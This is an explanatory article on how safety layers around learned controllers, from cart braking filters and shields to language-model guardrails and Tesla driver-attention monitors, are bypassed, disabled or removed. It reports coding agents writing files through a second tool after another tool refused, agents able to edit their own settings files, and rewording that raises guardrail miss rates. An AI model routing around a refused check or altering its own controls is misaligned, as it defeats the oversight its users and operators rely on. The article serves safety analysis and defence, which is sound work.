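# Circumvention and removal of external safety layers around learned AI controllers

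## What is a safety layer around a learned controller, and what does it guarantee?

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a system that chooses actions with a model trained on data. Examples include the driving model in an automated car, the policy that moves a robot arm, and the software agent that edits files for its user. Engineers often add a safety layer, a separate component that checks, changes or blocks the controller's actions, or checks the person using it, while the system runs. The layer protects people only while it remains in effect. That depends in part on the people who use, deploy and build the system, since they may want to bypass it, switch it off or remove it.

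Engineers put the check outside the controller because nobody can fully verify a large trained model in advance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that commercial aviation requires designers to deal with any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. But neural networks are often too complex for any rigorous guarantee. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) write that testing alone cannot guarantee safety for self-driving cars. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that a language model's behaviour comes from statistical patterns in vast amounts of text. A designer who wants a rule such as "avoid medical advice" therefore has no obvious place inside the model to write it.

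A separate safety layer can be small enough to analyse because it only has to enforce a safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues argue that checking the layer therefore gets no harder as the controller grows, and that nobody has to repeat the check when the controller changes. They add that designers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

### Why a layer has to look ahead

A safety layer has to act before harm begins, because an action can break no rule now and still steer the system into a state from which nothing can avert disaster. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the basic problem of safe control. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. They therefore distinguish the states that break no rule yet from a smaller "safe set" of states from which the available controls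 can keep the system from ever breaking one.

A cart rolling towards a wall shows the difference in numbers. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed and b its maximum deceleration. The cart needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so it is safe if v²/(2b) is at most d. If it is 4 m away, moves at 3 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², it needs 2.25 m to stop and is therefore safe.

The cart's learned controller makes a new decision every 0.5 s, and it now proposes to accelerate at +2 m/s². By the next decision, the cart would be moving at 4 m/s, 2.25 m from the wall, and would need 4 m to stop. Even with the brakes fully on, it would hit the wall at about 2.6 m/s. The layer therefore has to step in when the controller proposes the acceleration, while the cart is still safe.

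### Shields

A shield is a safety layer that lets only safe actions through. A program computes it from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learned controllers. The designer supplies a coarse model of how the environment can behave and a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. The program turns both into finite diagrams of states and transitions and combines them into a game. In each round, the environment picks what the controller observes next, and the system picks an action. The system loses if play ever reaches a state that breaks the rule.

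The program then computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid losing no matter what the environment does. The shield permits an action only if it leads into that region. In the paper's example, a water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry, and its valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at the highest rate with no outflow could add six litres.

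A shield can act before or after the learned controller chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the controller a list of safe actions to pick from. A shield that acts afterwards checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe, which works even on a finished policy that takes no account of the shield. If the cart could only brake fully, coast or accelerate fully, and accelerating were unsafe, the first kind of shield would offer braking and coasting. The second would replace a choice to accelerate with one of those two. The same shield can also run during training, although *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) warns that the learner may come to depend on it.

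Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no sequence of actions permitted by their shields breaks the rule as long as the environment stays within the model. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model would make it dangerous. The proof offers no protection if the real environment departs from the model, because the game counts that as a win for the system.

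### Safety filters

Many machines take commands on a continuous scale, such as torque or acceleration. A safety filter suits these, because it changes a proposed command as little as possible to keep the system safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the standard version, for a machine that obeys

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state of the machine (for the cart, its distance and speed) and u is the command. The term f(x) gives the change that would happen with no command at all, and g(x) gives the effect of the command. The designer chooses a barrier function h(x), a number that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. If the controller proposes the command k(x), the filter sends on the u that solves

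minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ∇h(x)·[f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

The objective is half the squared distance between the command the machine receives and the one the controller proposed. In the constraint, ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, which measures how h changes with each part of the state, so the left-hand side is the rate at which h changes under the command u. The function α is strictly increasing and equals zero at zero. The safety margin h may therefore shrink, but the maximum rate at which it may do so falls as h approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

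Ames and colleagues give the theorem behind the method. If every state has an available command that meets the constraint, and the gradient of h does not vanish on the edge of the safe set, then any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the constraint keeps the system inside the set. Such a controller also steers the system back if noise pushes it out.

For the cart, h is d − v²/(2b), the distance to spare after an emergency stop. It changes at the rate −v(1 + u/b), so when nothing is left to spare the constraint demands u ≤ −b, which is full braking. That version assumes a controller that adjusts its command continuously. The cart decides twice a second, so its filter has to make sure that h will still be at least zero at the next decision. After half a second at acceleration a, the speed is 3 + 0.5a and the remaining distance is 2.5 − 0.125a. The filter needs

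(3 + 0.5a)²/4 ≤ 2.5 − 0.125a, or a² + 14a − 4 ≤ 0

The largest a that satisfies this is √53 − 7, or about 0.28. The controller proposed +2 m/s², and the filter replaces this with 0.28 m/s², the nearest command that still leaves room to stop. The cart is then moving at 3.14 m/s with 2.46 m left, all of which it needs to stop. From there the filter permits only full braking, and the cart comes to rest just touching the wall, so a real design would add a margin.

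The underlying rule has a machine-checked proof. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) treats robots that drive in arcs among stationary obstacles, and shows that such a robot never collides if it accelerates only when its distance exceeds

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where A is the acceleration and ε the longest delay between decisions. For the cart at A = 2 this comes to 5.75 m, and at A = 0.28 to almost exactly the 4 m that it has. The proof is about an ordinary robot, but it carries over to any planner whose choices a runtime check holds to the same condition.

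According to *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), the filter's optimisation is generally hard to solve exactly when the controller makes decisions at intervals. The paper's filter checks about 7,600 candidate commands for a robot arm in roughly 10 milliseconds and, of those that pass, keeps the one closest to the original. A learned function scores the candidates, so errors in that function can let an unsafe command through.

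### Runtime assurance with a backup controller

In runtime assurance, a monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted backup controller when the learned one nears a limit. Hobbs and others also use the term for safety filters. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a formula for the usual design, the Simplex architecture. The monitor predicts the next state under the desired command. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, the machine receives the backup controller's command. For the cart, the backup is full braking, so the cart ends the half-second at 2 m/s with 2.75 m left, instead of at 4 m/s. This correction is much rougher than the filter's.

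*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup does not have to match the learned controller's abilities. It can be crude, but it has to be verified and take over in time. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a learned policy runs in front of a backup that its designers computed beforehand with standard control theory. The handover threshold is below the point at which the backup would run out of force. The policy is meant to perform well inside the limits, and the layer provides the guarantee. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) says such schemes need "a recoverable state and an effective controller". An aircraft in flight, unlike a cart, cannot reach such a state simply by stopping.

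The best-known safety layer in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues report that when the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn and was diving towards the Arizona desert. The system works regardless of who or what produced the dangerous command, so engineers can use the same design for learned controllers.

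### Guardrails and monitors

A guardrail is a safety layer around a language model or agent that screens its inputs, plans or actions. It usually relies on a classifier, a second trained model that sorts text into categories such as self-harm or hate speech and blocks or flags what falls into them. Ramnauth and colleagues cite Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API as typical examples. A guardrail for a software agent may also have to check tool calls, database writes or robot commands.

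A monitor watches the controller or its user and raises an alarm or triggers a response, like the camera in a car that checks whether the driver is looking at the road. An alarm alone doesn't change the controller's action, so it makes the system safer only if a person or another component acts on it.

These layers offer weaker guarantees than the cart's filter. Nobody has a formula for the states from which a conversation can no longer end well. Ramnauth and colleagues observe that the labelled examples behind a classifier cover only some harms, and that adjusting its threshold to miss fewer harmful cases makes it refuse more harmless requests. Most guardrails also judge one message at a time, whereas shields and filters were designed to look ahead. *Human-AI Safety* proposes a layer that would look ahead by changing a model's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user puts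 the wrong one in the oven.

### What the proofs cover

The theorems for shields, filters and backup controllers apply to the whole loop of controller, layer and machine, and establish nothing about the controller alone. After the filter corrects the cart's policy, the policy still outputs commands to accelerate at the wall. *Who Improves the Robot?* concludes that removing a filter after training removes its direct enforcement at runtime.

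Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a general guarantee for a gate that approves a set of actions at each step. The chance of any violation during a run is at most the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the approved set contains an unsafe action, plus whatever risk remains in the design-time safety proof. The bound holds even if someone replaces the controller with a hostile one during the run. It depends on the paper's "no bypass" assumption, which is that the machine executes a proposed action only if it is in the approved set and otherwise engages the fallback, and that the controller has no other channel to the machine. The proof assumes these conditions, so someone has to ensure that the actual machine meets them and continues to meet them.

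The guarantees also depend on the model, and Hobbs and colleagues write that they are invalid if the real system strays far from it. Suppose the floor is wet and the cart brakes at 1.5 m/s² where the filter assumes 2. After the "safe" command of 0.28, the cart reaches the wall at about 1.6 m/s, even though the filter worked as designed. Fulton and Platzer address this with two checks. A controller monitor tests whether an action obeys the verified rules, and a model monitor tests whether the world has just behaved as the model predicts. Their system starts with several candidate models, permits only actions that are safe under all of them, and discards any model that observations contradict. The guarantee then holds only if at least one candidate is accurate.

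However well a safety layer is designed, its sensors limit what it can guarantee. If an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another that looks identical to the sensors, the layer can block the dangerous action more often only by also blocking the safe one more often. Wan and colleagues prove a precise form of this trade-off. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and cannot stop in time. A safety layer that relied on the same faulty prediction would approve the robot's movement.

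Finally, the guarantee covers only the rule that someone wrote down. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that safety layers for automated driving mostly aim to prevent collisions and keep the vehicle on the road. It adds checks on whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its route.

### Exact, probabilistic and measured guarantees

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues guarantees that the bad event never happens in its model of the environment. When outcomes are partly random, such a shield may have to block almost every action, because most actions carry some tiny risk. Designers can instead aim for a probabilistic guarantee, which keeps the chance of the bad event below a set limit.

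*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that a shield that sees only the system's current situation cannot both keep the probability of disaster within a set limit and leave alone every policy that already meets that limit. In the paper's example, chance sends the system to one of two places with equal probability, each place offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on disaster is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one place stays within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. The shield cannot tell what the policy would have done in the other place, so it has to forbid the fatal action in at least one of them, which overrules a policy that met the limit. The paper also shows that a common practical type, the δ-shield, does not guarantee safety, because it blocks only actions that raise the risk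 by more than a set factor at that moment, and the risks it accepts can add up past the limit.

When designers have to estimate the model from data, the guarantee also has a confidence level, because the samples may be unrepresentative. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled experience to build a shield that, with a stated confidence, keeps the probability of a violation under a limit.

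Guardrails mostly come with measured guarantees, which give the share of harmful cases the classifier missed on a particular test set. That figure applies to inputs like those in the test set, and someone trying to get past the classifier will choose different ones. It also applies to a single attempt. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a check wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of admitting at least one of ten unsafe actions and a 92% chance of admitting at least one of fifty. Repeated attempts can happen without anyone intending to get past the check, because many systems propose another action after every rejection.

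### Who can defeat a layer, and how that differs from a fault

Three parties can invalidate the assumptions behind a safety layer. The user drives or instructs the system, the operator deploys it, and the maker builds it. A hobbyist who trains and runs a robot at home is all three.

Bypass means getting an unsafe action through while the layer is still running. On the cart, the filter would use a false distance, or the motor would take commands from somewhere else. Disabling means switching the layer off, temporarily or permanently, while it stays installed. Removal means taking it out of the system or replacing it with one that does not enforce the limits.

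A malfunction can have the same physical result as deliberate circumvention. The cart can hit the wall because dirt covers a sensor, a program contains a bug, or the brakes wear down. Engineers can estimate how often parts fail and add spares or self-tests, but a person who finds the safety layer a nuisance can defeat it on every trip and tell others how.

A safety layer can also be inactive without having been circumvented. The F-16 system is designed to stay passive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Its requirements include a way for the pilot to turn it off, so a pilot who does so has the designers' permission.

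## In what ways can people get past a safety layer?

Computer security has long dealt with users who may want to defeat the checks placed on them. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share the same computers, and it asked a panel how to contain a user who writes hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a "reference monitor". Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program's user may do.

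Anderson sets three conditions for such a mechanism. The computer must invoke it for every access (now called complete mediation), it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson argues that any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must be tamper-proof and verifiable too. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), adds that nobody can guarantee the mechanism's integrity if anyone can alter it, by program or by hand.

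A Honeywell computer of the time failed on all three counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program read and wrote files by calling the operating system, which ran without that restriction. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse and teams had broken into it several times.

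The same conditions apply to a safety layer around a learned controller, although its designers often focus on other questions. According to *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), runtime assurance concerns how an untrusted controller, a monitor and a backup work together, while a reference monitor concerns where the power to enforce a rule must be located. The paper specifies when an agent's high-risk action may proceed. It assumes that the deployment provides complete mediation, protects the checker and leaves no other path to the action.

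Anderson's conditions depend on the assumptions that the system can identify its user, that someone guards the equipment and the communication lines, and that the hardware works. For a machine that moves around, they also depend on accurate sensors.

A person can get past a safety layer by making any of these assumptions false. The table shows five ways to do so with the cart from the previous section.

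| Workaround | On the cart | Assumption it breaks | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| False inputs | The sensor reports 8 m when the wall is 4 m away | The layer receives accurate information | Bypass |
| Another path | The motor accepts commands that never reached the layer | Every command goes through the layer | Bypass |
| Misjudged request | The layer checks a dangerous command and approves it | The layer's judgement is correct, and someone has verified this | Bypass |
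| Official off switch | The operator selects a mode without the layer | The layer is always in use | Disabling |
| Altered software | Someone deletes the filter or changes its limits | Nobody can tamper with the layer | Removal |

### False inputs

Suppose the cart is again moving at 3 m/s, 4 m from the wall, but its distance sensor reports 8 m. The controller proposes the same acceleration as before. The layer calculates that the cart will have 6.25 m left and need 4 m to stop, so it allows the command. Even with full braking from then on, the cart hits the wall at about 2.6 m/s.

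The calculation was correct but used the wrong distance. If the sensor keeps adding 4 m, the result is worse, because the layer brakes the cart to stop 4 m beyond the wall, and the cart reaches the wall at 4 m/s.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an ordinary safety filter was supposed to keep a real drone inside a 6 m square. The drone flew a fixed route under a conventional autopilot rather than a learned controller. The researchers falsified its position data in four ways, and in three of them the drone left the square while the filter was running. Drivers similarly feed false signals to attention monitors by putting weights on the steering wheel and doll heads in front of the camera.

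*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) explains that the filter's guarantee holds only if its command is safe in the true state. A falsified sensor hides that state, so Tan and colleagues gave their filter two sets of measurements. The filter works out every state that would fit the recent data if one measurement were false, then picks a command that is safe in all of them. If a cart's two distance sensors read 4 m and 8 m, the cart would have to behave as if the wall were 4 m away. This keeps it safe whichever reading is false, but makes it slow down unnecessarily if the wall is 8 m away.

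With the new filter, the drone returned to the square and resumed its route. But the design protects against only one falsified measurement out of eight. In the flight tests, the second set of measurements was a copy of the first. A person who can falsify both of the cart's sensors can still drive the cart into the wall.

### Another path to the machine

A monitor for a software agent typically suspends each tool call, works out what state the call would produce, and then executes or blocks it, as *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes. It can check only the calls that reach it. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors at the tool-call level see only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor runs at a lower level, which all the agent's inputs and outputs must pass through.

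In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents and found that the access checks were built into individual tools. One agent's file tool refused to write outside the permitted folder, but in all five runs with a live model, the agent wrote the file there with a different tool. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had refused. Anyone who instructs such an agent can benefit from this gap, even without knowing it exists.

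Even a safety layer's designer can find it hard to determine how many paths the layer covers. *Governed MCP* (2026) first reported that its gateway between agents and the rest of a computer checked all 123 paths. Its developer withdrew that claim after a recount found 59 paths, of which the gateway checked 43. A layer's own logs do not show what happens on the paths it misses. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) notes that records of the checked path look the same whether the system behaved safely or something dangerous happened on another path.

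Some gaps come from timing. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In all five, another action in the same step could take effect during the pause, before the person clicked "reject." When Khan ran live models in unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not appear. Khan's repair is a gate outside the framework that holds every action until someone decides, but it too works only if every action goes through it.

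### Off switches and altered software

When a safety layer has an official off switch, complete mediation depends on whoever controls the switch. Anderson's argument about programs that skip the check also applies to people who can turn it off. If a pilot can turn off the F-16's ground-collision system, safety depends partly on the pilot's judgement about when to do so.

Whether a layer is tamper-proof depends on who might tamper with it. Li and colleagues applied Anderson's conditions to eleven kinds of defence for software agents. Rules written into the model's instructions failed, because the model may ignore them and other text may override them. Checks that run outside the model passed the tamper-proof test, which was whether the agent could modify them. But a user who installed such a check on their own computer can delete it.

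One workaround can also make another easier. In the mode that skips permission prompts, all three coding agents could write to their own settings files, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the agents then adopted the changes.

People can disable a layer without touching it by taking away something it needs. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a failure in shared power, memory, scheduling or state estimation can disable a robot's policy and its safeguards together. If only the layer fails, the outcome depends on whether the system is fail-closed, meaning it stops or loses ability without the layer. Li and colleagues tested two permission monitors that rely on a language model by making that model's replies empty, malformed or missing. In all ten combinations, the monitors blocked the agent's action after one to three minutes of retries.

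### Requests the layer misjudges

A safety layer can approve a dangerous action even when its inputs are accurate, its software is intact and it controls every path. Attackers try to cause this when they reword their instructions to a robot run by a language model. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves several limits on what a gate can do, where a gate is a guardrail that checks each action before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another.

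Ray begins with an ideal gate that never errs about the facts its rule depends on, and proves that it can stop every violation without interfering with runs that obey the rule if and only if two conditions hold. Every violation must become definite at some particular action, and the gate must have enough memory to tell whether the next action would be that one. A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets both conditions, because the gate needs only a running total per recipient and day. A gate without memory could check the size of each payment but not the total.

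A gate that has to decide at once cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." When the agent proposes the payment, there is no way to tell whether the confirmation will come. The gate cannot reverse a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment may interfere with a run that would have obeyed the rule. A monitor like the one in *Kairos* can hold an action and release it later, so it can enforce more rules than such a gate.

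A more expressive rule language also makes the gate harder to verify. Ray shows that if the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can determine in every case whether a set of rules would ever block anything. A more restricted language that can still express spending limits and revoked permissions avoids this problem.

Real guardrails have to estimate many of their facts, such as whether an email contains personal data. For example, a classifier might rate 70% of harmless requests as low risk, 25% as medium and 5% as high, but rate 10% of unsafe requests as low, 30% as medium and 60% as high. If the guardrail blocks only high ratings, it blocks 5% of harmless requests and misses 40% of unsafe ones. If it also blocks medium ratings, it blocks 30% of harmless requests and misses 10% of unsafe ones. It can catch every unsafe request only by blocking low ratings too,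 which means blocking all requests. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that each miss rate has a minimum rate of false blocks, which no rule or combination of classifiers using the same information can beat.

Ray measured this trade-off with 23 language models acting as classifiers on 132 instructions. When the target was to miss at most 10% of violations, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. When the target was 5%, every model blocked every instruction. This is largely because the sample contained only 35 violations and Ray used half of them to set each threshold, which is too few to certify a 5% miss rate for any classifier.

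Ray also ran a software agent through 949 test episodes with attacks. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict gate reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls and lowered the share of tasks completed from 25% to 18%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed. In paired reruns, some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Ray proves that classifier scores and records of runs without a gate are therefore not enough, in general, to predict how well a gate will work.

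### Why calibration fails under attack

A maker can choose the classifier's threshold from a sample of known violations. If a task has H actions and the maker wants the chance of any violation to be at most δ, the gate must miss no more than a fraction δ/H of violations at each step. For ten actions and a 5% limit, that fraction is 0.5%. Ray's guarantee for this method holds for any distribution of scores, but like other measured guarantees, it covers only violations that resemble those in the sample.

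If someone who rewords requests to get past the gate can raise the miss rate at each step by up to η, the limit on the chance of a violation rises from δ to

δ + Hη

With η at 20 percentage points, this comes to 0.05 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.05. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 2.05 guarantees nothing. Ray found increases of this size in practice. With the threshold fixed and the underlying request unchanged, one short addition to the text that the classifiers read raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested.

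A maker who knows the largest possible η can compensate by setting a stricter threshold, but this causes more false blocks. The compensation works only if η is below δ/H, which is half a percentage point in the example.

### How much protection remains

A classifier's catch rate describes only the unsafe commands that it checks. To estimate the share of all unsafe commands that a layer stops, multiply three figures:

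effective protection = share of time on × share of commands checked × catch rate

Suppose a layer is on 75% of the time, 90% of commands go through it while it is on, and it catches 97.5% of the unsafe commands it checks. The layer then stops about 66% of unsafe commands (0.75 × 0.90 × 0.975). A perfect classifier would raise this only to 67.5%, while keeping the layer on all the time would raise it to almost 88%.

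Multiplying the three figures assumes that they are independent. Unsafe commands must be as common when the layer is on as when it is off, and as common on the checked paths as on the others. If people switch the layer off for their riskiest work, it stops less than 66% of unsafe commands. For example, if half of all unsafe commands occur during the 25% of the time when the layer is off, the first factor falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the layer stops only 44%. If people switch it off only for harmless work, it stops more than 66%.

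The formula also gives an average over all commands, which is a poor measure of protection against someone looking for a way through. The gateway in *Governed MCP* checked 43 of 59 paths, or 73%. If an agent used all the paths equally often, the gateway would check 73% of its commands. But someone who knows of one unchecked path that can do the damage can send every dangerous command along it, and the gateway would check none of them.

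## What do drivers do to the systems that check their attention?

A partially automated car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, but its driver has to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Volvo's Pilot Assist. Full Self-Driving is a learned controller, while older systems mix trained and hand-written software to varying degrees, but the driver has the same job in all of them.

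In runtime assurance terms, the driver is the backup controller. Engineers can't verify in advance, as they can with a braking program, that a particular person will be watching the road when the system fails, so the carmaker adds a monitor that checks the driver throughout the trip. This monitor becomes part of the safety case, the argument that the car is safe enough to use. If it registers an attentive driver when nobody is watching the road, the car keeps driving without a backup.

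The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, tests these monitors. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes effective monitoring as essential to making partial automation safe, and says there is little evidence that the automation itself makes driving safer.

### What the sensors measure

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024) that no product on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so the car has to infer attention from behaviour. The easiest evidence to collect is whether the driver's hands are on the steering wheel. A torque sensor measures the turning force on it, and the car reminds the driver if the sensor detects none for a while. Some makers use touch sensors instead.

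A torque sensor does not detect a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it. When Mueller and colleagues filmed Tesla drivers, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel in 52% of the initial reminders for which the video showed the hands. The sensor also cannot distinguish a hand from anything else that moves the wheel, and drivers ended 126 of the 3,858 reminders by moving it with another part of the body, such as a knee.

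A cabin camera comes closer to measuring attention because it tracks the driver's head or eyes, but a face pointed at the road is still only indirect evidence of attention. Tesla's system warns a driver who looks away for a few seconds, according to *Chinese Drivers Are Using Tiny Plastic Heads to Fool Tesla’s Autopilot Safeguards* (2026). If the driver ignores the warning, the car can shut off the assistance, and Tesla can ban the driver from using it for a week.

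### From false hands to false faces

When Tesla introduced Autopilot in 2015, the car waited about three minutes before it warned a driver who put no force on the wheel. Owners call these warnings "nags". Tesla later cut the wait to about 30 seconds, although it kept changing between software updates. Jake Fisher, head of car testing at Consumer Reports, gave these figures in Krisher's *Tesla is allowing no-hands driving with Autopilot for longer periods*.

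Sellers soon offered devices that imitate the force of a hand on the steering wheel. One, the Autopilot Buddy, cost $199. Its website advertised it as a way to reduce "nagging" but insisted that it was only for track use, according to *Device That Fools Tesla’s Autopilot Is in Government’s Crosshairs* (Fleishman, 2018). In June 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sent the seller a cease-and-desist letter and gave it until June 29 to certify that all US sales had ended. The agency could act because it regulates such add-ons as motor vehicle equipment. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) explains that the device stopped the car from warning drivers to return their hands to the wheel, which could endanger them and other road users.

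The seller stopped taking American orders but continued to offer the device abroad, and imitations stayed on the market, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads*. Such devices bypass the monitor by giving it false input. People who run open-source driving software such as openpilot can also edit the monitor itself.

Cameras could detect drivers who had satisfied the torque sensor without watching the road. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot impose rules, recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers strengthen their monitoring. Krisher reports that every company except Tesla replied, and that most other makers now use an infrared camera. Tesla's 2020 Model 3 had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it when Mueller and colleagues collected their data in 2021 and 2022.

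In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in the United States to improve its driver monitoring. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the recall followed a two-year NHTSA investigation into crashes, some fatal, that happened while Autopilot was in use. Electrek says the recall brought camera monitoring to North America, but Fisher says the cameras already monitored drivers who used Full Self-Driving in 2022.

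Camera monitoring came later to China, where Tesla said in 2021 that it had not turned on the cameras in its cars, citing privacy and Chinese law. Drivers there first responded to the monitoring by covering the lens. Tesla then warned owners that assisted driving would not work with an obstructed camera, so the system failed closed against that trick. *Chinese Drivers Are Using Tiny Plastic Heads to Fool Tesla’s Autopilot Safeguards* reports that miniature heads then appeared on the market. It dates the first camera workarounds to October 2025, while Electrek places the start of camera monitoring in China in 2026.

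The plastic heads that drivers use to try to fool attention-monitoring cameras come in dozens of varieties, many modelled on celebrities, and cost $10 to $40 on ordinary shopping sites. Software can easily detect a blocked camera, but to detect a figurine it has to distinguish a plastic face from a real one.

### How well the figurines work

The most detailed evidence is an anonymous Model 3 owner's account in *Chinese Drivers Are Using Tiny Plastic Heads to Fool Tesla’s Autopilot Safeguards*. He said he had used a figurine for about 250 miles of a 400-mile trip and could go 30 minutes without an interruption. He also supplied a video of himself eating with one hand and filming with the other. Electrek describes the same drive, so the two articles are not independent evidence. InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* also reports the practice.

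These reports show that people sell the figurines and that at least one appears to have worked for a long time. Nobody has reported how many drivers tried one and failed, how performance varies with light or software version, or how many cars have one. A driver whose figurine worked also has more reason to post a video than one whose car kept issuing warnings.

It is unclear which driving systems people used them with. The owner's account concerns Autopilot on a highway. The article that carries it says Full Self-Driving was unavailable in China, but Electrek wrote in the same month that Tesla had just launched it there. Tesla has also been inconsistent. Electrek (2026) found in August that the company had announced the system in China in May and then renamed it. It also found that China was missing from Tesla's list of subscription markets but still appeared on its US website as a place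 where the system was available.

Crash records are unlikely to show how much harm the workarounds cause. IIHS reported in August 2026 that police usually don't note in crash reports when a driver was talking, texting or handling a phone. If investigators often miss a phone, they may also miss a figurine that the driver has removed.

In August 2026 China's market regulator concluded that torque sensing alone was not enough and that Tesla's existing monitor did not adequately alert drivers who looked away from the road. Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) recalls over 2 million cars in China* (2026) reports that the recall covers 2,740,642 Model 3s and Model Ys built in China between March 2019 and December 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also puts the number at about 2.7 million. Tesla's remedy is a software update that adds camera monitoring to torque sensing.

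If the car requires both signals, a driver has to falsify both. This is harder than falsifying one, but sellers already offer a product for each. The recall therefore does more to help drivers who become distracted without meaning to than to stop those who deliberately defeat the monitor.

### Drivers who learn the timing

A driver can also get past a reminder system without buying anything, by learning how long it waits before issuing a reminder. Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. After about an hour and a half of training, each person used the car as their own for a month, while cameras recorded their face, their hands, the display and the road.

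Autopilot relied on torque sensing at the time. Its first reminder was a silent message and a flashing light on the display, which lasted up to about 15 seconds. If the driver did not respond, the car added tones. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent stage. Their behaviour changed over the month:

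| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of an initial reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Initial reminders became 26% more frequent and escalated ones 64% less frequent. Drivers had learned to respond before the warnings became unpleasant. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Around the initial reminders, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the shares spent looking off the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points.

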